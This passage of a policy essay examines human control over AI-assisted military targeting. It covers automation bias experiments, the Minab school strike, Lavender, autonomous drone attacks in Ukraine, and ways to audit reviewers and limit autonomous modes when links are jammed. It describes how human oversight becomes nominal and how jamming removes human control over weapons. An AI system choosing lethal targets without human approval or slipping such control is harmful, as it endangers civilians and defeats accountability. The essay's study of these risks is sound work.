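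- authority to refuse, without having to prove the machine wrong or suffering for it later;
- a workload that leaves room for thought, even about the tenth bus of the shift.

Independent information is the easiest of these to overlook. An operator who checks the label "military truck" against the same picture the software used may well repeat the software's mistake, and two officers who read the same database entry are relying on a single source.

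An operator can have formal authority to refuse an attack without being free to use it in practice. If the last operator who refused an attack had to explain the decision to a colonel, and those who approved attacks never had to explain theirs, the other operators will have noticed that refusing brings more scrutiny.

### Automation bias and lost attention

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a farm truck that the software has labelled military. In an *error of omission*, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by missing a bus that the software did not flag. Triggers may encourage errors of omission, because an operator who expects the drone to flag every problem has less reason to look for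 one. People can also reject a machine's advice when it is more reliable than their own judgement, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*.

Supervisors on the loop must also watch for rare events, which people do badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Someone supervising a drone over an empty road has much the same task, and may be in the fifth hour of watching when the bus appears.

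### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on a military task with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep their own or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

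Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. By comparison, telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

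However, someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one is using the machine well. These rates count that person together with someone who does the reverse, so they are better at showing who follows the machine than who follows it too much.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the two by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. On the easier aircraft, where a careful person could verify the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include the trials in which the AI's advice was right, about half the total. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed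 it about 8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the others about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That comparison is weakly supported. There were 236 cadets, each saw five easy aircraft, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had such advice. The analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's first answer, and keeping a correct answer in that case is no sign of aversion. Kahn and colleagues also warn that they cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

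The cadets responded sensibly to evidence about quality. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had gone through extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues think that military education probably helped, and governments already put faith in training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. But the study cannot prove that training made the difference. Fewer than half the cadets invited took part, the two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the comparison group identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

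### What a screen task leaves out

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test attention in the fifth hour of a shift. Their mistakes could not kill anyone, and no commander was waiting for their answers. They also answered before seeing the AI's answer, whereas a drone operator usually sees the machine's label first and may never form a separate view.

The advice was also wrong far more often than any force would tolerate in a weapon. This matters because a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one. Better software could therefore make people less likely to catch the remaining mistakes.

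The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could change an answer. These errors matter for supervisors on the loop, because psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Letting the countdown to an attack run out may therefore feel easier than approving the same attack.

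Other differences favour the real operator, who may know the road, can telephone someone and has much stronger reasons to be careful. The results are therefore a poor forecast of error rates in combat. They are more useful for comparing ways of training people and presenting advice. However, the task had a correct answer that anyone could find by looking at the wings and tail, and neither experiment tested how a machine's advice affects a different sort of judgement, such as whether the deaths of four bus passengers would be excessive.

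### The Patriot shootdowns and Lavender

In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three American and British airmen in two separate accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its *identification friend or foe* equipment, which distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame human failures and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

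The machine was wrong and people failed to correct it. A more sceptical crew might still have fired, since a crew that believes a missile is coming risks its own life by waiting. The easiest thing for a force to change beforehand would have been the habit of relying on the automatic settings. In a unit with that habit, an operator who doubts the screen has to go against both the machine and the unit's normal practice.

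Kahn and colleagues describe Lavender and Gospel as software that Israel used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. The dispute over Lavender is about how long people spent on each decision. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

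Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders had decided to require. The short review times therefore remain an allegation. Records of how long each review took and what the reviewer looked at could show whether the reports are true, but outsiders do not have them.

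Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviews may not have been good enough. Reviewers who carefully apply a low standard of confidence will still approve attacks on civilians. The fault would then lie with whoever set the standard, and an inspector who watched only the reviewers would miss it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media give a higher toll.

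The school's site had once belonged to a military compound. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, people reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers working from the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt that the target was military. Another reviewer with the same record would probably have approved the strike too.

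The Pentagon's target-development platform also had a trigger of sorts. CNN's sources said that it displayed alerts when old information needed to be verified again, and that senior commanders set them aside (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and much of the intelligence on fixed sites was more than ten years old. Two sources said that the commanders acted for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to the CNN text carried by KEYT. An alert that a busy commander can dismiss alone is a weak safeguard. Arkin's rule that two people must sign to overrule a refusal would have suited this case better.

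AI's role is less clear. American officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they put down to ordinary human failure. Later in the year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

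These accounts are compatible. If staff stopped checking because they expected an alarm, that was both a human failure and an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. None of this shows that AI picked the school as a target.

The reviewers also had little time and little help. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a fresh half-hour check of each would have taken more than 500 hours of work. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, although SAN reports that a handful of replacements came later. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven had earlier allowed an army corps with twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than two thousand. But a smaller staff has fewer people who might remember the school.

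The evidence is strongest on the outdated record, which Just Security describes as the core finding of the preliminary military inquiry. Most of the other evidence comes from unnamed officials. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, and it does not seem to have published the report since. Despite the outdated record, a UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime.

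### NATO's work on control across a system's life

By the time an operator sees a bad record, it may be too late to provide a better one. This is the main argument for the approach of HFM-330, a NATO research group that spent four years on human control of military AI. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes the group's work. The paper does not represent British policy.

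The group built on six dimensions of human control that an earlier NATO team had proposed. The person should:

- be free to choose among the possible courses of action;
- be able to change what the system does, either live or through limits set beforehand;
- have time to decide and intervene;
- understand the situation well enough;
- understand the system's state and the reasons for its recommendations;
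- be able to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances, and how its environment will affect it.

Each of these is a matter of degree. An operator might have plenty of time to consider the bus and still not know why the software classified the truck as military.

The group then traced how people create or lose this control during a system's life, from policy and design through testing, training and planning to the mission. People report mistakes and lost control at a debriefing afterwards, and the process starts again when engineers retrain the software or commanders move it to a new environment. In Minab, people lost control well before the strike, when nobody connected the analyst's tool to the target database.

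The group drafted sample contract requirements to help designers. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The square brackets mark a blank for each project to fill. For the drone, a project might specify at least 90 seconds between the alert and the last moment the missile can turn away, and test this with real operators. The project should set the figure by observing how long a proper check takes. If officials base it on how fast they want the drone to attack, they may set a time too short for anyone to think.

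The dimensions cover most of what judgement needs, but they leave out workload and pressure from superiors. Workload matters because an operator who passes every test with one drone may fail with five. Boardman and McNeish mention elsewhere that there may be too many systems for people to supervise, and that organisations need a culture in which people report mistakes. They accept that people may not be able to supervise fast defensive systems live. They also say that researchers still have to work out how to maintain control when many systems interact, and how to reassess it quickly during an operation.

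### Telling nominal oversight from real oversight

Boardman and McNeish call an arrangement *nominal human control* when a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, and has little or no power to affect the result. From outside, this can look the same as real control, because both produce a record of a named officer approving an attack. To tell them apart, an inspector has to look at patterns across many decisions.

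The simplest is the approval rate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists three signs researchers use to identify excessive reliance on a machine:

- people accept its advice more often than the advice is right;
- they accept wrong advice more often than right advice;
- they accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone more often than they accept right advice when they would have been wrong alone.

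Suppose the drone's software recommends 100 attacks, and investigators later find that it identified the target correctly in 90 of them. Three reviewers consider the same 100 recommendations.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations approved, out of 90 | 88 | 81 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations approved, out of 10 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Total approved | 90 | 90 | 98 |

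The third reviewer approved more attacks than the software had correctly recommended, so at least eight of those approvals had to be mistakes. An inspector could work this out without looking at any cases. The second reviewer has the same approval rate as the first, but approved nine in ten of both the correct and the wrong recommendations. Someone could get that result by refusing every tenth case without looking at it. An inspector can therefore use approval rates to detect some bad reviewing, but not to confirm that reviewing is good.

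Time per decision is also a limited measure. If the required checks take at least a minute and the typical approval takes eight seconds, the reviewers are not making the checks. A long review does not prove that the reviewer made them, because the reviewer may have been dealing with something else. Comparing easy and difficult cases is more informative. Reviewers who think about their decisions should usually take longer over a truck beside a clinic than over one in an empty desert, so identical times for both are a bad sign.

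Planted errors are the best test, because the inspector already knows the right answer. The force adds false recommendations to the reviewers' queue, in a simulator or with the weapon disconnected, and counts how many they approve. It should also plant correct recommendations, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every error. Some of the errors should be impossible to detect from the machine's display, such as a school that the database still lists as a barracks, so that only reviewers who consult another source can find them.

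Like staged tests of a trigger, tests with planted errors need many cases. A team that catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The errors also have to be rare, or the reviewers will be unusually alert. At one planted error in every 50 cases, 20 errors require 1,000 reviews. The inspector has to spread the reviews over ordinary shifts, including the last hour of the night, and the crew should not know when the test is happening.

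An inspector can check moral judgement by planting a test case in which the crew is asleep and seeing whether the reviewer notices this, considers waiting and can give a reason for the decision. The inspector can't score the decision itself, because moral questions have no agreed answers.

The inspector should also examine refusals. If nobody has refused an attack in a year, or superiors overturn almost every refusal, reviewers probably have no real authority to refuse. Interviews with reviewers can help, provided their commander is not in the room.

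A force can routinely require reviewers to record their own view of a target before they see the software's, as the aircraft experiments did. This provides the evidence for the third sign of excessive reliance and may also reduce automation bias. It takes extra time, so a busy force might do it for a random sample of cases.

### If people are unreliable too

One reasonable objection is that all this effort protects a judgement that is often poor. Human judgement made the result worse in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

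A force should compare how the machine alone, the person alone and the two together perform on the same cases. Defenders of human review can point to Pentagon data, published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. But image recognition has improved since then, so a case for human judgement that depends on those figures will be out of date after the next test.

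The comparison has to consider how serious each mistake is. Suppose the software identifies 95 of 100 vehicles correctly. A reviewer corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules four correct identifications, which lowers the total to 94. If the three corrections saved farmers' trucks and the four new mistakes let army trucks escape, most people would still want to keep the reviewer. If the reviewer's mistakes killed farmers instead, the force should let people overrule the software only to hold fire, not to attack a vehicle it has identified as civilian.

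That change would not settle what to do about the bus, because no test set contains the correct answer. People also answer such questions inconsistently. A force can measure this by giving several officers the same case separately, and can require a second opinion on the kinds of cases where they often disagree. Their disagreement does not show that a machine would answer better, since its designers would have to choose whose answers it should copy.

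Bad conditions also contributed a lot to the human mistakes in these cases. The Vincennes crew were under extreme stress, and the officers who approved the Minab strike were rushed and had an outdated record. Machines can help correct some of this. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), and Palantir has built tools that look for inconsistencies human reviewers missed. These tools might well have caught the fence and the second entrance. But before the strike, staff reportedly expected Maven to catch such things, so Central Command needs to plant outdated records among the real ones and test whether staff still check when the new tools raise no alarm.

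## Deciding what happens when no person can be reached in time

A weapon that refers a decision to a human reviewer may get no answer, either because the attack is too fast for anyone to respond or because the weapon has no working link to a person. Advocates of greater autonomy often cite both reasons together, but the two situations call for different instructions. If a ship's gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the ship may be lost, whereas a drone that holds fire over a road usually misses only the chance to hit a truck.

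### Attacks that are too fast

Some British naval ships carry Phalanx, a gun that shoots down anti-ship missiles at short range. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a parliamentary inquiry, it can reportedly track up to six targets at once. In automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision.

If a missile approaches at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar detects it six kilometres away, it will hit in 20 seconds. If the ship's gun can reach only the last 1,500 metres, it has five seconds to fire. The reviewers in the earlier road example took three minutes to review each vehicle.

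General Murray expects the same problem on land. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that he always had a lawyer beside him at the mapboard, but that a future war would not allow 30 seconds to talk with one. His answer for missiles and drones was to let the system fire at targets that meet preset criteria.

A person therefore has to make the judgements before the missile appears. The captain decides whether the threat justifies automatic fire, finds out where friendly aircraft will be, and decides when to switch the gun back to manual. Firing is the more cautious choice here, because the missile carries nobody and the ship may carry two hundred people. The main danger is misidentifying what is approaching, as in the Patriot accidents of 2003. The captain can reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only at objects that fly too fast for the crew to assess, and requiring approval to fire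 at anything slower.

Someone on the bridge can still switch the gun off, but that is a weak safeguard. Watts reports that as air-defence operators went from controlling systems to supervising them, some appeared to lose track of the situation and of how the systems chose targets. Supervision will probably be less effective when a captain leaves the gun on automatic for a week than when it is on for an hour.

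This exception is easy to stretch. Defence in Depth's *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019) predicted that autonomy would enter gradually through defensive systems, because a human monitor makes them too slow and there is no firm definition of a defensive weapon. A commander could call the drone on the road defensive if it hunts rocket launchers that threaten a town. But a launcher has a crew, and there may be several minutes to ask a person whether to attack it. An exception for speed should therefore name the objects it covers, such as incoming missiles and shells, and avoid the word "defence".

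### Links that fail

A drone circling over a road usually leaves enough time for a person to make the decision, but enemy jamming or a hill can cut off its radio link. In Ukraine, both armies have had to plan for this.

The usual solution to a jammed link still leaves the choice of target to a person. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that an operator finds and designates the target, and software guides the drone through the final seconds even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this *last-mile autonomy*. In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use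 the technology.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The chance that the hourly bus arrives in that time is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in ten minutes. An approval given seconds earlier is therefore still a good guide to what is on the road, provided the operator looked at the surroundings as well as the truck.

Some Ukrainian units may go further. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes AI that helps to recognise and select targets in long-range strikes on Russian logistics, where the operator is too far away to fully control the attack. One expert told UNN that an operator can guide a drone to the right area and leave it to search for the target after contact is lost. The expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone may go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

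Jamming can also defeat the limits meant to make a drone safe without a link, because many of them depend on the drone's estimate of its position. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, which Ukraine blamed on Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the Latvian military discussed a theory that the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. Nobody has confirmed this, but the drone on the road faces the same danger. If its position estimate is three kilometres out, it will misplace every clinic and village on its map.

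A commander can often predict that a drone's link will fail, though rarely exactly when. If the enemy jams a stretch of road every day, sending a drone there amounts to deciding that it will operate without human contact. The commander should make that decision openly before launch rather than treat the lost link as an emergency afterwards.

### What the drone should do without an answer

Planners have to choose a *default*, which is what the system does if nobody answers. Suppose the drone has found a truck when the link to its operator fails. The table compares four defaults.

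| Default | What the drone does | Military cost | Legal and moral risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Follows the truck and keeps trying to make contact | The truck may escape, and the enemy learns that a jammer protects it | Low, unless the truck is about to attack someone |
| Return | Flies back until it regains the link or reaches its base | It loses sight of the truck and uses up fuel | Low, if it can still navigate |
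| Continue only against an approved target | Attacks this truck if the operator had already approved it | It cannot attack any other truck it finds | The scene may have changed, or the drone may have locked on to a different truck |
| Continue freely | Attacks any truck that matches its description | Lowest at first, but it may waste weapons or hit friendly troops | Nobody has judged this truck or what is near it |

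Holding fire works well in combination with returning. The drone could wait for two minutes, then fly back to where it last had a signal, send its video and repeat its request. This plan would lose some trucks. It also requires a drone that can land. Many small attack drones can't, so planners have to choose somewhere for those to crash safely when the fuel runs out.

If the link fails, letting a drone continue against an approved target is a reasonable compromise, provided the approval expires quickly. British forces have ordered the Switchblade 300, a small American attack drone. Watts reports that, according to its manufacturer, operators must approve each strike and can "wave off" the drone if, for example, a civilian enters the area. Nobody can do this without a link, so the drone has to break off by itself if a person or vehicle appears near the target. The approval should also lapse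 if the drone loses sight of the target.

Under this default, the drone would finish its attack if the link failed in the last 18 seconds and the road stayed clear. It would turn away if the bus arrived. It would also leave the sleeping crew alone, unless the operator had seen them and approved the attack anyway.

Continuing freely is much harder to justify. Jamming makes it impossible to ask a person, so the duty to take every feasible precaution no longer requires asking at that moment. But an unverified truck does not become a lawful target just because nobody is available to verify it. Even if the drone could recognise army trucks reliably, which might satisfy Sari, it could not decide whether the deaths of four bus passengers would be excessive. A force could let a drone continue freely only where it had good reason to expect no such question would arise, which rules out a farm road.

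Allowing a drone to choose its own targets after it loses its link also lets an enemy remove human control by jamming the signal. A hill that blocks the signal would have the same effect. A lost link should therefore never give a drone more freedom than it had before, so the drone may finish what a person approved or do less.

### Two attacks without human approval

Most of the evidence for the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut comes from one man, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine published its report on 10 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises the interview. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode", with no connection to an operator and no video. Piloted drones later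 inspected the area, and the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy supplies drones, so he may have an interest in advertising what they can do. But Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, so the story would be awkward to invent at an embassy event. Other officials there said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

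The test does not establish that drones are more effective with people in the loop, because nobody has published what ten piloted drones would have achieved on the same ground. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown this, which is possible, since it was reportedly run only once.

The Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July 2026 has much better evidence, which The New York Times published on 24 August. Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons for thinking that no operator chose the final target:

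- the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator;
- about six flew together, and none of them transmitted a radio signal;
- some contained a small Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software;
- the computer's memory was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that listed what it should attack.

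Hindustan Times reports that the petrol station the operators had chosen was 14 kilometres from the front line, and that the drone that missed its target there hit the wall of an apartment building. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, and the death toll later rose to three.

The investigators were all on one side of the war, and reporters photographed two wrecked drones but not the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas are still strong evidence that nobody could have approved or stopped the attack at the end. The claim that propane tanks were the target is less certain, because it depends on how the investigators read the code. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous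 targeting.

Neither attack is certain to be the first of its kind. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been able to attack without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes this. Watts explains that such disputes are hard to settle because outsiders can often find out what a weapon's software can do, but usually cannot verify whether an operator authorised a particular strike.

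The people who launched the drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia had decided beforehand to do without an operator. The Ukrainian team sent its quadcopters out with no connection, and the Russian drones could not receive a reply. These cases are evidence of what happens when a force chooses free continuation from the start, rather than when a referral fails, and they provide little evidence about whether an emergency ever made it necessary.

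### The case for removing the human

Al Carns, a former marine who was then Britain's armed forces minister, made the best-known case for such a choice in late May 2026, after a drone industry summit in Riga. He told the Financial Times there must be a human in the loop, but that forces also need to be able to remove that person "when required", since their enemies will be indifferent to human control. He said some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them, and insisted his view was consistent with government policy.

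Carns was probably right about the policy, since the 2022 standard accepts preset limits as a form of control. But the newspaper reported that some officials were pushing to go further and make human involvement optional. A senior British military official had already warned in a December lecture that machines were "hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine".

In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Henry Gates of the defence company Helsing says Britain has to "move fast" because other countries will not listen to its views on regulation if it has no AI weapons. Gates also thinks military AI could deter conventional war the way nuclear weapons deter nuclear war.

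Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that other NATO countries were also debating whether to relax their constraints, and that the United States was pushing for fully autonomous weapons. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress the armed forces would soon have a new command for autonomous warfare. Semafor also quotes a senior American special operations officer who sounded less eager, saying that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

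Carns's argument is strongest when the enemy attacks too fast for a person to answer. If a hundred drones attack a base together, defenders may die while approving each shot. The argument is weaker for the drone on the road, because the enemy's indifference to human control does not shorten the time available to the operator watching a fuel truck. Some enemies will always be indifferent to it, so if that were enough to justify removing the human, "when required" would cover the whole of any war against them.

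The enemy's conduct is not a valid legal reason either. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, violations by one side do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. An enemy that fires without checking its targets may force a ship to switch its gun to automatic, but the ship's side still may not attack trucks without checking what they are.

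Carns could fairly reply that he asked for an ability, not for permission to use it freely. A force might well want weapons with an automatic mode that it rarely switches on, but it has to keep that mode under control. In his Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako warns that a software update can spread new autonomy across many units faster than doctrine can adapt, and that commanders may come to see removing people as a practical necessity before any policy allows it. He wants the Pentagon to issue a memorandum that specifies when humans may and may not be out of the loop.

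### Replies from lawyers and campaigners

Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, accepted part of Carns's position. She told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions, but that doing so could put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* goes further, holding that distinction and precautions require human judgement. Dorsey's claim is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on whether they do.

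Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability. Afterwards, it may be impossible to establish what the drone detected or targeted. If it kills someone unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, the commander is unlikely to be prosecuted, because there was no intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants states that field unpredictable weapons to have enforceable duties, and the companies that build them to be liable.

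The objection applies most strongly to free continuation. If the operator approved a particular truck seconds before the link failed, investigators can examine the pictures the operator saw. If the drone chose the truck an hour later and destroyed itself in the attack, they may have only the launch order. A second drone can film the result, as in the Ukrainian test, but its footage will not show what the road looked like when the first one attacked.

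*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, challenges the military case. It argues that reliance on autonomy becomes a weakness because targeting software can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, and enemies will exploit it with false data and electronic warfare. On this view, a ruthless adversary is a reason for more caution. ARI also thinks that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Carns could use that claim for his own side, since removing a supervisor who only rubber-stamps loses very little, but it better supports giving people time to decide, or narrowing what the machine may do when they have none.

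Campaigners also doubt that governments would keep an exception small. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), criticises the Pentagon for rejecting the AI company Anthropic's condition that its products not be used for fully autonomous weapons. It adds that a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement, although the directive containing it seems to have remained in force. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a ministry cannot tell whether an exception is working.

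Official British policy requires human involvement, despite the officials who wanted it to be optional. After the UN conference in November, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Pollard also said that autonomous weapons can help forces operate where the enemy contests access, which is where communication links are most likely to fail. In that answer, he did not say what a weapon should do when they fail.

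### Keeping an exception narrow

An exception for necessity can leave very few cases in which the principle applies. Suppose a force sends 100 drones a week over a jammed road and 70 lose contact. If a drone may choose its own targets once it loses its link, the exception covers 70 of the 100 flights. The enemy could extend it to all 100 by buying more jammers.

Four limits would prevent this.

The system may fire without approval only at incoming missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft. This follows Murray's distinction between people and equipment, and it would exclude the truck because somebody is driving it. The target should also be an immediate threat, since a rule based on equipment alone would include the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia.

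The commander limits the system to a named area small enough for staff to check, such as the airspace around a ship. The system stops if it cannot confirm its position by a method that jamming does not affect.

**Duration.** Permission expires by itself, perhaps after an hour for a ship's gun or 20 seconds for an attack an operator has already approved. Renewing it requires a new decision. Without a time limit, a captain who switched a gun to automatic during an attack might leave it that way for the rest of the voyage.

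Ministers or senior commanders should decide in advance which weapons may have an automatic mode. A named commander should switch the mode on, record why a person could not decide in time, and report every use. Neither the operator nor the software should be able to declare the emergency alone. A higher headquarters should review the reports and suspend the permission if civilians die or if units start using the mode routinely.

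Phalanx could meet all four limits. The test near Bakhmut would fail the first limit because the drones killed soldiers, even if few civilians remained in the area. The Zaporizhzhia drone would fail the limits on target and place because its operators sent it to a petrol station in a city, where there was no threat to stop. A record of who authorised each attack would make it easier to hold those people responsible, but would not make either attack acceptable under these rules.

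Testing has to cover the exception as well as normal operation. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) recommend mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI. They note that Britain agreed in August to train its military systems on Ukrainian battlefield data. Such data may help a drone recognise a Russian truck through smoke. But testers also need to jam its communications link and satellite navigation during an approved attack, send a bus down the road and see whether the drone turns away.

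These limits could leave civilians unprotected. Suppose the drone on the road loses contact just after finding a truck whose crew are preparing to fire rockets at a crowded town, and nobody has approved an attack. Under the limits, the drone would leave, and people in the town might die. A commander who foresaw this could ask a higher authority to let the drone attack launchers, which are military by nature, on one empty kilometre of road for ten minutes. If the road ran past houses, the request should be refused, and the force would have to protect the town in another way, such as by keeping a crewed aircraft nearby or using guns that shoot down the rockets.
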